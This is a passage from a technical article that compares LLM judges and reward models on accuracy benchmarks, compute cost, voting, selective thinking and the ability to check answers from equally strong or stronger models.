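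Zhang and colleagues tested their Mix-GRM against one scalar and several generative models with 7 to 16 billion parameters, on RM-Bench, RMB, PPE and two versions of RewardBench. The table's third column excludes the two RewardBench scores.

| Model | Average of five benchmarks | Average without RewardBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix-GRM (8B) | 79.4% | 75.9% | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (scalar) | 76.5% | 69.5% | 61.7% |
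| FARE-8B | 75.9% | 73.3% | 62.5% |
| RubricRM-8B | 74.7% | 71.7% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1-7B (from Qwen2.5) | 70.1% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 68.8% | 69.8% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 65.2% | 64.5% | 59.1% |

Averaged over all five benchmarks, the scalar model beats every generative model except Mix-GRM. Most of that lead comes from RewardBench, where it scored 93.9% on the first version and 79.7% on the second. Without those two scores, it is about level with RM-R1 and JudgeLRM, and behind FARE and RubricRM. The third column is probably the fairer comparison, because developers of scalar models have long used RewardBench to compare models and some of their training data may overlap with it. These averages also include many preference items, so they are only a rough guide to correctness.

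FARE-8B and RubricRM-8B are newer judges trained without reinforcement learning. FARE was fine-tuned on 2.5 million examples, while RubricRM uses one model to write criteria for the question and another to judge by them. On the correctness items alone, FARE averages 73.3%, RubricRM 71.3% and DeepSeek-GRM 66.5%. Although fine-tuning did poorly in the J4R experiments, FARE's result shows that it can produce a competitive judge when there is enough data. However, Zhang and colleagues' simplest model, which wrote unstructured critiques, reached 76.4% after reinforcement learning with only 30,000 examples in total.

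The order changes again when the judges choose among several answers. Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten solutions to each of a set of MATH problems, and each judge picked one for each problem. Mix-GRM's picks were correct 43.2% of the time, RM-R1's 37.7% and FARE's 35.2%. FARE is well ahead of RM-R1 in the table but slightly behind it here, which is another reason not to choose a judge of correctness by its average over general benchmarks.

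All of these small judges scored lower than large general models used with only a prompt. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 87.2% over the same five benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 86.4%. On PPE, Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.4% and Mix-GRM 64.8%.

### Why do reruns give different scores?

When Zhang and colleagues reran RM-R1, they mostly got higher scores than its developers had reported, though one might expect developers to report the better scores for their own judge.

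| Model | RewardBench: Chen and colleagues / Zhang and colleagues | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5 | 85.2% / 82.3% | 70.2% / 75.1% | 66.4% / 69.9% |
| RM-R1-7B, R1-distilled | 80.1% / 83.5% | 72.4% / 76.6% | 55.1% / 65.1% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 75.2% / 79.0% | 64.7% / 78.5% | 53.1% / 73.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 92.5% / 93.9% | 70.1% / 72.4% | 69.3% / 74.4% |

JudgeLRM's scores differ most between the two sets of tests, by nearly 14 points on RM-Bench and 20 on RMB. Its average over these three benchmarks is almost ten points lower than RM-R1-7B's in Chen and colleagues' tests, but about one point higher in the later tests. All four models scored higher on RMB in the later tests, including the scalar model, which writes no critique that could be misread, so the two groups probably scored RMB differently, in addition to any differences in prompts.

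Output format can matter even more. When Xu and colleagues reran several judges on JudgeBench, the R1-distilled RM-R1 scored 54.29% at 32B and 46.86% at 14B, but only 16.29% at 7B, below the 25% expected from coin tossing. They report systematic output-format problems in the 7B model and in JudgeLRM-7B, which scored 33.71%. A verdict that the scoring program can't find counts as a failure, however good the reasoning before it. The 7B RM-R1 scored 83.5% on RewardBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so its JudgeBench score is a poor measure of its ability to judge.

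Even without such faults, the setup can change a score by more than training does. Tan and colleagues had reported 46.00% for CompassJudger-7B on JudgeBench. Xu and colleagues got 34.43% with the benchmark's scripts, 45.71% with their own implementation, and 49.14% with their own prompt. These scores for the same model span nearly 15 points, about twice the gain from J4R's training. The prompt also affects the ranking. CompassJudger-32B scored 59.14% with its original prompt, above J4R, but it ranks below J4R in the main comparison, where it ran with Xu and colleagues' prompt.

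Whether J4R has caught up with larger judges also depends on the scoring rule. On ReasoningJudgeBench, J4R's consistent accuracy of 45.04% is close to RM-R1-32B's 46.39% and GPT-4o's 45.25%. But J4R makes the same choice in both orders on 81% of pairs, compared with 66% for RM-R1-32B. When each judge makes the same choice twice, RM-R1-32B is right 70% of the time and J4R 56%. If every verdict was readable, average accuracy over both orders is about 63% for RM-R1-32B, 58% for GPT-4o and 55% for J4R.

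## What does the thinking cost, and would the same compute buy more elsewhere?

RM-R1-32B is about eight points more accurate than J4R on ReasoningJudgeBench, averaged over both response orders, but it uses far more compute per verdict. It generates an average of 1,792 tokens per JudgeBench pair, compared with 270 for J4R, which has 7 billion parameters.

A judge spends compute on a verdict in two stages. It first reads the question and both answers, and it can process all those tokens at once. It then writes its thinking and its verdict one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In both stages, a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so

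compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

Xu and colleagues apply this formula to the tokens each judge writes. J4R needs 3.8 trillion operations (2 × 7 billion × 270), and RM-R1-32B needs 115 trillion (2 × 32 billion × 1,792), about 30 times as many. For models such as DeepSeek-R1, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should include only those parameters.

This count leaves out the judge's input tokens. The two answers in a JudgeBench pair average 1,123 tokens together, so with the question and instructions the input might total about 1,500 tokens. J4R would then process 1,770 tokens in total and RM-R1-32B about 3,290, and the ratio of RM-R1-32B's compute to J4R's would fall from 30 to about 8.5.

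How long a judge takes to respond depends mostly on how many tokens it writes, because the hardware must fetch the model's weights from memory for every token written, whereas one fetch serves many tokens during reading. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on Qwen3-8B in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* that can give its verdict either immediately or after thinking. A verdict took 0.12 seconds without thinking and 27 seconds with it. At those speeds, 100,000 verdicts given one after another would take a little over three hours without thinking and 31 days with it.

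Developers can shorten both times by processing many pairs together. In reinforcement learning, a judge can also evaluate finished answers while the generator is still writing others. This reduces the waiting time, but the judge performs the same number of operations, and the developer still pays for them.

### Thirty votes from a small judge

Xu and colleagues tested how well J4R would do with as much compute as a larger judge. For each judge with at least 14 billion parameters, they divided its generation compute by J4R's, had J4R judge each pair that many times, and took the most common verdict. They drew these votes at random from 128 samples and averaged the results over 100 draws.

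| Larger judge | Tokens it writes | Its consistent accuracy | J4R votes at equal compute | J4R's consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-14B | 213 | 50.29% | 2 | 57.87% |
| CompassJudger-32B | 213 | 54.57% | 4 | 62.00% |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 533 | 46.86% | 9 | 64.10% |
| RM-R1-14B | 1,622 | 46.86% | 12 | 64.48% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 395 | 48.57% | 15 | 64.59% |
| RM-R1-32B | 1,792 | 54.29% | 30 | 64.94% |

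J4R scored higher in every comparison, but with a single verdict it was already ahead of all six judges, at 56.86%. Thirty votes raised that score by 8.1 points. The first four votes added 5.1 points and the first nine added 7.2, so the last 21 added less than one.

Voting corrects mistakes that a judge makes only some of the time. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on 70 of 100 pairs and always wrong on the other 30. A single verdict per pair gets 56 right on average, three votes get 63 and nine votes get 69. Adding more votes cannot raise the total above 70, because every vote on the other 30 pairs is wrong.

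Some of J4R's gain may also come from the scoring rule. Its single verdicts average 66.3% accuracy over the two orders, and consistent accuracy is lower than that average by half the flip rate. Voting could therefore raise consistent accuracy to nearly 66% just by removing random flips, without making the judge any better at finding the correct answer. J4R's consistent accuracy with voting is 64.94%, which is below that limit, so the test doesn't establish that voting improved its judgment.

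The same rule may also make RM-R1-32B look worse than it is. The model changes its choice on about a third of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs when the order of the responses is swapped. If it does so as often on JudgeBench, about 71% of its single verdicts are correct, averaged over both orders.

J4R's 30 votes and one verdict from RM-R1-32B no longer use equal compute once reading the pair is counted. The 30 votes take about two thirds as much compute as the verdict if the software stores the processed pair and reuses it for every vote, and about 3.5 times as much if J4R has to read the pair again each time.

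Even with 30 votes, J4R remains below the 70.57% that o3-mini reached at low effort.

### More votes or longer thinking?

Voting helps less on PPE's correctness pairs, where each judge sees a pair in only one order and consistency between orders doesn't affect the score. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 32 verdicts from each J1 model and took the majority. They also list DeepSeek-GRM's results with 32 samples filtered by its meta reward model. Each cell below gives the score for one sample and then for 32.

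| Part of PPE Correctness | J1 8B | J1 70B | DeepSeek-GRM-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.6% / 67.5% | 79.0% / 79.9% | 64.8% / 68.1% |
| Mathematics | 70.0% / 76.6% | 86.0% / 88.1% | 68.8% / 70.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 53.2% / 55.7% | 65.9% / 66.5% | 55.6% / 56.9% |
| Coding | 53.1% / 54.6% | 66.0% / 66.5% | 50.1% / 50.8% |
| Instruction following | 54.0% / 54.9% | 67.3% / 67.2% | 59.8% / 70.4% |
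| Average | 59.2% / 61.9% | 72.9% / 73.7% | 59.8% / 63.2% |

Voting added 2.7 points for the 8B model and only 0.8 for the 70B model. Both gained most in mathematics, where a judge that works out the answer may occasionally make a mistake that other samples avoid. DeepSeek-GRM gained 3.4 points, but more than 60% of that came from instruction following. Its average gain on the other four parts was 1.6 points.

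For J1, a larger model was a much better use of compute than more votes. If both sizes generate verdicts of similar length, 32 votes from the 8B model took 3.7 times as much compute as one verdict from the 70B model. The 8B model's votes were still 11 points less accurate.

Longer thinking can also help more than voting. Jayarao and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3 4B, counting input tokens as part of the compute. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, combining several verdicts given without thinking took three times the compute of a single such verdict and added only 0.7 points, whereas thinking added 19 points with 2.45 times the compute. On Chat Hard, combining verdicts added 1.6 points, while thinking added 18.7 points with 1.87 times the compute.

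Jayarao and colleagues also put seven solved examples in the prompt. This used 8.74 times as much compute as the baseline in the Reasoning category, because the judge had to read all the examples every time, and it added only 2.1 points. Storing the processed examples would avoid most of that compute, and storing the processed pair would likewise reduce the compute for the extra votes, but neither would make the verdicts more accurate.

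Each vote starts from scratch, so it can't use what the other votes worked out. Within one long chain of thought, a judge can finish a calculation, check it, and return to a step that looked doubtful. If a judge can't settle a question in a few hundred tokens, more attempts of the same length may all fail in the same way. But votes can run in parallel, so 30 of them can take little longer than one, while a chain 30 times as long takes at least 30 times as long to write.

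Chen and colleagues tested longer chains by training several versions of an R1-distilled 14B judge, each with a different output limit, from 512 to 8,192 tokens. Accuracy averaged over three benchmarks rose with the limit. They tested each version at the same limit they had trained it with, so the experiment doesn't show how much an already trained judge would gain from a higher limit.

### Thinking only on uncertain pairs

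Many pairs don't need thinking. In the Reasoning category, Jayarao and colleagues' judge was right with and without thinking on 79.85% of pairs, and right only with thinking on 16.58%. If a developer could identify that second group in advance, the judge would need to use thinking on only about one pair in six.

Wu and colleagues designed their model to identify such pairs from its own confidence. They first trained it to predict the better answer, A or B, as its first token. Then they used GRPO to train the same model to reason at length whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. The model gives a fast verdict on every pair, and the software adds "tie" if the model's confidence is low.

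The software starts slow thinking only if two signals both fall below their averages on training pairs that the fast verdict got right. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts, |P(A) − P(B)|. If the model gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.45, the gap is 0.05. The second is the average of −log(probability) over the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B. A low value means that the model gives noticeable probability to tokens that aren't verdicts.

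| Benchmark | Always fast | Always slow | Mixed | Tokens saved by mixing | Time saved by mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% | 9.5% |

Compared with always thinking, the savings come with almost no loss of accuracy, but they shrink as the pairs get harder. On JudgeBench, the time per verdict fell only from 32.1 to 29.0 seconds, because the model was rarely confident enough to skip the thinking. The 22.5% average saving that Wu and colleagues report therefore overstates the saving on hard pairs.

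Confidence was a fairly reliable signal. Over the three benchmarks, 214 (3.8%) of the 5,687 verdicts the model gave without thinking were wrong, and thinking would have corrected 64 of those.

On JudgeBench, at least one of the fast and slow verdicts was correct in 90.3% of cases, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that better routing could still raise accuracy a good deal. That seems too optimistic, because two verdicts with unrelated errors would include a correct one about as often. The fast verdict was wrong in 35.4% of cases and the slow one in 27.8%, so unrelated errors would make both wrong in 9.8% of cases, and the actual figure was 9.7%. To reach 90.3% accuracy, the software would have to know which verdict to trust whenever they disagree, which is much the same problem as judging the pair.

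Another way to detect uncertainty is to see whether several quick attempts agree. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes E-GRM, which first samples five short responses. If at least four agree, it returns their answer. Otherwise it writes several chains of thought, and a small scoring model picks the best one.

On the MATH dataset, E-GRM skipped the long reasoning on 58% of items and scored 78.4%, compared with 75.2% when it always reasoned at length. Xue and colleagues state that this cut compute by 49% and waiting time by 62%, but in their own table compute fell by 33%, from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations, and time fell by 35%, from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. They probably calculated the 49% from the lower number, since 23.4 is 49% more than 15.7. The test seems to measure how well the model solves problems, so it is only indirect evidence about judging pairs. Agreement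 can also mislead, because five quick responses can all contain the same mistake.

A small reward model can also pass its uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, as the 8B reward model in Uncertainty-Router-8B does with DeepSeek-R1. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, the router at its best setting scored 91.6% on RewardBench and 81.9% on RM-Bench, while their own mixed model, which uses no outside judge, scored 92.0% and 87.9%.

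The average compute per pair in such a system is the first model's compute plus the share of pairs passed on times the strong judge's compute. Suppose the first model uses 1 unit per pair and the strong judge uses 100. If the system passes on 20% of pairs, it uses an average of 21 units per pair instead of 100. If the first model is uncertain about 90% of pairs and the system passes them on, the average is 91 units, so routing saves little. A collection of only hard pairs is probably closer to the second case.

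### Would a scalar model do as well for less?

A scalar reward model scores responses without writing any reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 73.4% on JudgeBench, slightly above their own 8B model even when that model always thinks (72.4%). Both start from Qwen3 models. The breakdown for their model covers 700 JudgeBench verdicts, twice the number of pairs, so its score appears to be an average over both orders. An average, unlike consistent accuracy, doesn't put the model at a disadvantage against the scalar model when its verdict flips with the order.

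The scalar model was trained on 20 million annotations, compared with 20,000 examples for Wu and colleagues' model, so large amounts of labelled data may replace some of the thinking at judging time. A developer who already has such a scalar model can get verdicts with very little compute, but creating the labels takes substantial resources. The scalar model's advantage also doesn't hold on RM-Bench, where it scored 82.6% and the thinking model scored 88.2%.

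Using extra compute to sample a scalar model again doesn't help, but using it to run a larger scalar model can. The 4B version of the Skywork model scored 69.3% on JudgeBench, and the 8B version scored 4.1 points higher. Thinking added only 2.4 points to Wu and colleagues' 4B model, from 67.0% to 69.4%, and increased the time per verdict from 0.05 to 21 seconds.

DeepSeek's scalar and generative reward models both have 27 billion parameters, though DeepSeek first fine-tuned the generative one on 1.27 million judging examples, according to Whitehouse and colleagues. On PPE's correctness pairs, one pass of the scalar model beat 32 filtered samples from the generative one with well under a thirtieth of the compute. But that lead came entirely from coding, where the scalar model may only have preferred shorter programs. On the other four parts, the generative model needed 32 samples to match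 a single scalar pass, averaging 66.4% to the scalar model's 66.2%.

The case for written reasoning is stronger when the judge must pick the best of many answers. In the *Reward Reasoning Model* experiment, the reasoning judge picked a correct answer from 32 candidates far more often than the scalar model. But even a knockout tournament takes 31 written comparisons, and the developer could use that compute to generate more answers instead.

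Suppose an 8B generator writes answers of 1,000 tokens, and a 32B judge writes 1,792 tokens per comparison. Counting only the compute used to generate tokens, one comparison takes about as much as seven more answers, and the whole tournament about as much as 222. If each answer ends in a single number, the developer can take the most common number and doesn't need a judge. This works when the generator reaches the right result more often than any particular wrong one, so it fails if the generator usually makes the same mistake. It also can't be used for proofs, which have no short result to count.

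### A small judge that thinks longer, or a larger one?

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Luna, Terra and Sol (smallest to largest), and users can set how much each one reasons. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three as judges of AI agents that operate a computer. The judge reads the record of an agent's steps, including screenshots, and decides for each step which subgoal the agent is pursuing, whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step advances or completes it. The main score measures agreement with human labels on these four questions, with 100 as perfect agreement.

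A smaller judge at maximum effort often matched a larger one at lower effort for less money. Terra at maximum effort scored 80.9 and cost 22% less than Sol at medium effort, which scored 80.1. Luna at maximum effort scored 75.7 and cost about a sixth as much as Terra at low effort, which scored 75.6.

More reasoning effort didn't always help. Terra scored 77.2 with reasoning switched off, higher than at low, medium or high effort. Higher effort also tended to make Terra and Sol worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible.

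Each task has about 145,000 input tokens, while the judges' output ranges from about 2,000 to 18,000 tokens. Because most of the tokens are input, extra thinking adds relatively little to the total cost. Luna wrote more than nine times as many output tokens at maximum effort as it did with no reasoning, but its total cost rose by only 62%.

A pair of answers is much shorter than an agent task, so thinking makes up most of the cost. Wang and colleagues' totals imply prices per million input and output tokens of $0.20 and $1.20 for Luna, $2 and $12 for Terra, and $4 and $20 for Sol. The last column of the table shows what judging a pair with 1,500 input tokens would cost at these prices if each judge wrote as much as it did on an agent task.

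| Judge and effort | Agreement with human labels | Tokens written | Cost per agent task | Estimated cost per answer pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, maximum | 75.7 | 18,111 | 5.1 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Terra, low | 75.6 | 2,609 | 32.0 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Terra, maximum | 80.9 | 18,266 | 50.8 cents | 22.2 cents |
| Sol, medium | 80.1 | 3,631 | 65.1 cents | 7.9 cents |

Luna at maximum effort would still cost less than Terra at low effort, but by about a third instead of five sixths. Terra at maximum effort would cost nearly three times as much as Sol at medium effort, because it generates five times as many tokens at more than half the price per token. On short pairs, the larger judge with less thinking can therefore be cheaper.

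## Can a reasoning judge compare answers from a model as strong as itself or stronger?

A developer who wants to check the answers of the strongest available model has to use that same model or a weaker one as the judge. Most of the gains reported so far come from the easier case where the judge is stronger than the generator, meaning that it solves more of the questions itself.

GPT-4o generated JudgeBench's main answer pairs, and similar or weaker models generated the answers in ReasoningJudgeBench and PPE. A recent judge such as Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore stronger than the models whose answers it compares in all three benchmarks. High scores on these benchmarks are useful to someone who wants to train a small model with a large judge, but they are weak evidence that a judge could compare its own answers or those of a stronger model.

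### When the judge wrote both answers

Tan and colleagues tested judges of equal strength on the 270 pairs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. The table gives consistent accuracy with the Arena-Hard prompt.

| Judge | GPT-4o's 350 pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 270 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Each model judges the pairs it wrote less accurately than the other model does. But GPT-4o also scores slightly lower on Claude's pairs than on its own, and Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude reasons better and so writes pairs whose answers are harder to tell apart in general.

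A rough calculation splits Claude's drop of 19.5 points into two parts. It assumes that a score depends on the judge's ability, the difficulty of the set, and a fixed penalty when the judge wrote the pairs itself. The four scores then imply that the penalty is 8.4 points and that Claude's pairs are 11.1 points harder than GPT-4o's for any judge. The calculation fits the four scores exactly, so they can't be used to test it, and each score on Claude's pairs has a standard error of about 3 points. Claude's set contains proportionally more knowledge pairs (154 of 270), but this explains little, because reweighting the scores on GPT-4o's pairs to match lowers them by only about a point.

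Judges may do worse on their own pairs because the questions were selected for the generator's unreliability on them, and another model may find many of those questions easy. Claude could also be making the same errors as a judge that it made as a generator. If the judge marked a random sample of its own answers, the selection effect would disappear, but the shared errors would remain.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models mark answers to nine sets of problems as correct or incorrect, one at a time. They did not select questions that one model found difficult. The answers came from the judge itself, other models in its family, or models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more accurate judges overall. But they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and slightly fewer from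 other families. Even across families, judges accepted more wrong answers when the answering model's solutions resembled their own.

Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by how much higher the share of correct answers is among those it accepts than among all answers. If a generator is right 60% of the time and the answers the judge accepts are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 points. For Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, the gain was largest when they judged other families and close to zero when they judged themselves. This may be because these models already check their work while solving, and a mistake they miss then is one they will probably miss again when judging. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

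A judge from another company might avoid this problem, but perhaps less so among the strongest models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

### Programs written by stronger models

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used generators much stronger than GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote candidates for all three parts of the benchmark, and four other models, including Claude 4 Opus, added programs to the first part. The problems come from LiveCodeBench and date from May 2023 to April 2025.

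That part has 2,103 pairs of programs that try to solve the same problem. In another 2,409 pairs, the judge sees a faulty program and its error message, then compares two attempted repairs. In the last 840 pairs, it compares two test cases, each with an input and a proposed output. A program counts as correct if it passes all of LiveCodeBench's unit tests, and a test case does if its output matches the known correct one. The judges could not run any code.

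Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges in both orders and averaged the results.

| Judge | Type | Average over the three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning model | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | reasoning model | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning model | 76.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | reasoning model | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning model | 65.6% |
| RM-R1-32B | reasoning model trained to judge | 62.6% |
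| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | chat model | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | chat model trained to judge | 56.4% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | scalar reward model for code | 55.3% |

No judge without long thinking reached 60%. Qwen3-8B scored nine points higher than Self-Taught-70B, which has about nine times as many parameters. Training a reasoning model to judge did not help with code. RM-R1-32B scored five points lower than the model it was trained from, the R1-distilled Qwen 32B in the table. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data used to train judges contains too little code.

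For some judges, accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer in all three parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order.

The generator made a larger difference. The next table covers pairs of programs from the first part, with the judge shown only the code and its comments.

| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs | Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs |
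|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 82.8% | 90.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.3% | 66.2% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Average of 12 judges | 62.1% | 69.3% | 79.5% |

All 12 judges did worst on Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6 points lower on them than on Claude's, but the average judge dropped 17.4 points, so there is no sign that judging its own work made it less accurate. It still scored higher on them than Claude 4 Sonnet did. When the judges saw the full responses, including any text around the code, Claude 4 Sonnet led on Gemini's programs by 72.3% to 69.9%, but that gap is too small to mean much with 256 pairs.

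Jiang and colleagues selected problems the same way JudgeBench did, which also affects this comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably solves more of the easy problems on every attempt, which leaves harder ones in its set. The lower scores therefore reflect both harder problems and less obvious bugs.

The gap widens when the judge chooses among several programs. Jiang and colleagues also sampled five programs per problem and required the judge to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this 81.9% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs, but 42.5% of the time with its own.

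A judge's score on one generator's answers is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on another's, though it may still help in choosing a judge. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) repeated part of its test of seven judges with a second generator. The judges' ranking carried over in four of the five conditions it could measure, but their scores did not. Rankings can also change. For example, QwQ-32B matches Claude 4 Sonnet when judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs but is nearly eight points behind when judging Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

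### From marking one answer to comparing two

Most other research on answers from strong models has the judge mark a single solution. A simple rule connects the two tasks. Suppose a judge marks each answer in a hard pair separately and picks the one it accepts, or tosses a coin if it accepts both or neither. Its expected accuracy on pairs is then

½ × (share of correct answers it accepts + share of wrong answers it rejects).

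This quantity is called balanced accuracy. A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers but rejects only 17% of wrong ones scores 56%. It accepts both answers in most pairs, so it usually picks one at random.

A judge can often do better when it sees both answers together, because it can concentrate on where they differ. In CodeJudgeBench, QwQ-32B also scored programs one at a time from 1 to 5. The correct program scored higher in 46.1% of pairs and lower in 7.3%, and the rest were ties. With half credit for ties, its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with about 76% when it judged the same programs side by side. Qwen3 judges of three sizes also gained about 5 to 11 points from side-by-side comparison. Balanced accuracy is therefore probably a conservative estimate of how well a judge would compare pairs, provided that the correct and wrong answers come from the same generator and similar questions.

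### Varying the judge and the generator separately

For *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues used 15 models, ranging from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, as both generators and judges. The models answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model then judged answers from all 15, reasoning in writing before marking each answer correct or incorrect.

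Nearly all the judges had more trouble finding errors in stronger generators' answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers in mathematics, but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same family, so shared errors may explain part of this drop, but the trend appeared in all three subjects. The judges' ability to recognise correct answers changed much less.

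Question selection can't easily explain the result, because Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. They attribute the result to the kinds of errors models make. Weaker models make easily visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the judge finds little to object to in the rest of the answer.

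Judges that solved more problems were generally more accurate, but the benefit depended on difficulty. On medium-difficulty problems, accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. On hard problems in the other two subjects, stronger judges were barely more accurate than weak ones, and on hard text-reasoning problems the judges did worse than guessing. The judges may have repeated the generators' mistakes, as in the earlier toy model.

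Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as filters that discard answers they judge wrong. With strong generators, both filters raised the share of correct answers by at most about ten points, and GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller model. Filtering helped weaker generators more. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between Gemma 2 9B and the stronger Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

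Most of these models are chat models from 2024. Zhou and colleagues report that errors from strong generators are also harder for reasoning models to detect, though longer thinking helps.

### Checking olympiad proofs

A proof is hard to mark automatically because it may have no final answer to compare with a known solution. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* from 80 problems set in mathematics competitions since 2024. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all with thinking enabled, wrote 200 solutions. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They marked 780 steps as wrong, counting any step that contained an error, lacked sufficient justification or followed from an earlier error.

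Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges. For each one, they report the ordinary average and the harmonic mean of two figures, the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. The first two columns give the shares themselves, calculated from these averages. The last column gives balanced accuracy on whole solutions, which count as wrong if any step is wrong.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Whole solutions |
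|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 78% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 38% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 57.0% |

The judges differ mainly in how many errors they catch. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, both chat models, mark nearly every step as correct. Even a fairly strong reasoning judge can accept a claim that the solution has not fully justified. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input. The expert marked the step as wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, a reasoning model from ByteDance, accepted it.

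More thinking helped here, as it did on JudgeBench. The harmonic mean for gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 at low effort to 70.9 at high effort, while a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort attempts hardly changed the low-effort score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a proof has to be checked in sequence, so one careful reading is more useful than several hurried ones.

The encouraging scores of two weaker judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, on whole solutions probably overstate how well they could compare two solutions by GPT-5. Only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, so many of the wrong solutions are Claude's, and its errors were the easiest to catch. A judge can raise its score by telling Claude's weaker solutions from GPT-5's better ones, which it can't do with JudgeBench's pairs.

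Hard2Verify also reports how well models judge their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85.1% in GPT-5's. It caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's. Gemini's errors may be hard to catch in general, not just for Gemini.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) is a more recent test that uses partial credit instead of a yes or no. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues inserted errors into model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed solutions. Two experts graded each from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most, was 0.76, where 1 is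 perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. None of the 20 language models tested reached that level, although most ran with thinking at a high setting where available.

The inserted errors may differ from those a strong model makes on its own. The original solutions were also public, so a judge might have memorized them and could use them to detect the change. That should have made the task easier, but the models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

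Ospanov and colleagues improved proof grading by having a model argue for each possible grade and then rate how fair each argument was. This raised kappa by 26.4% over an earlier grading method. The result suggests that, as with the code pairs, comparing worked-out alternatives can be easier than choosing a grade directly, though here the alternatives are grades for a single proof.

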